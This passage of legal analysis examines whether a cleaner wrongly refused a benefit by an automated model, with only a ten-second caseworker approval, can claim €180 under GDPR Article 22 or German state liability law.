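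The cleaner has a better chance under the GDPR, which lets people claim compensation from the organisation that controls their data for financial and other losses caused by a breach of the regulation. The cleaner could argue that the office made a solely automated decision without the legal authority and safeguards that Article 22 requires. The cleaner would still have to show that this breach, rather than the mistake about monthly pay alone, caused the €180 loss. An argument that the data were inaccurate is weaker, because the cleaner did receive €1,600 that month.

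National law may also provide compensation for official mistakes. In Germany, the state generally pays when an official negligently breaches a duty owed to a member of the public, and it can recover the money from the official only if the breach was intentional or grossly negligent. A German caseworker who approved the refusal because there was no time to read the payslips would therefore probably pay nothing, while one who had time but left them unread on the screen might have to reimburse the state.

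The GDPR claim depends on whether a court considers the ten-second approval real human involvement or a formality. If it was real involvement, Article 22 doesn't apply, and the cleaner loses the strongest argument for the €180. If it was a formality, the office has to show which law allowed the model to refuse the claim. To avoid that, the office would have to prove that its caseworker really reviewed the decision, and the best evidence would be a record that somebody had opened the payslips.
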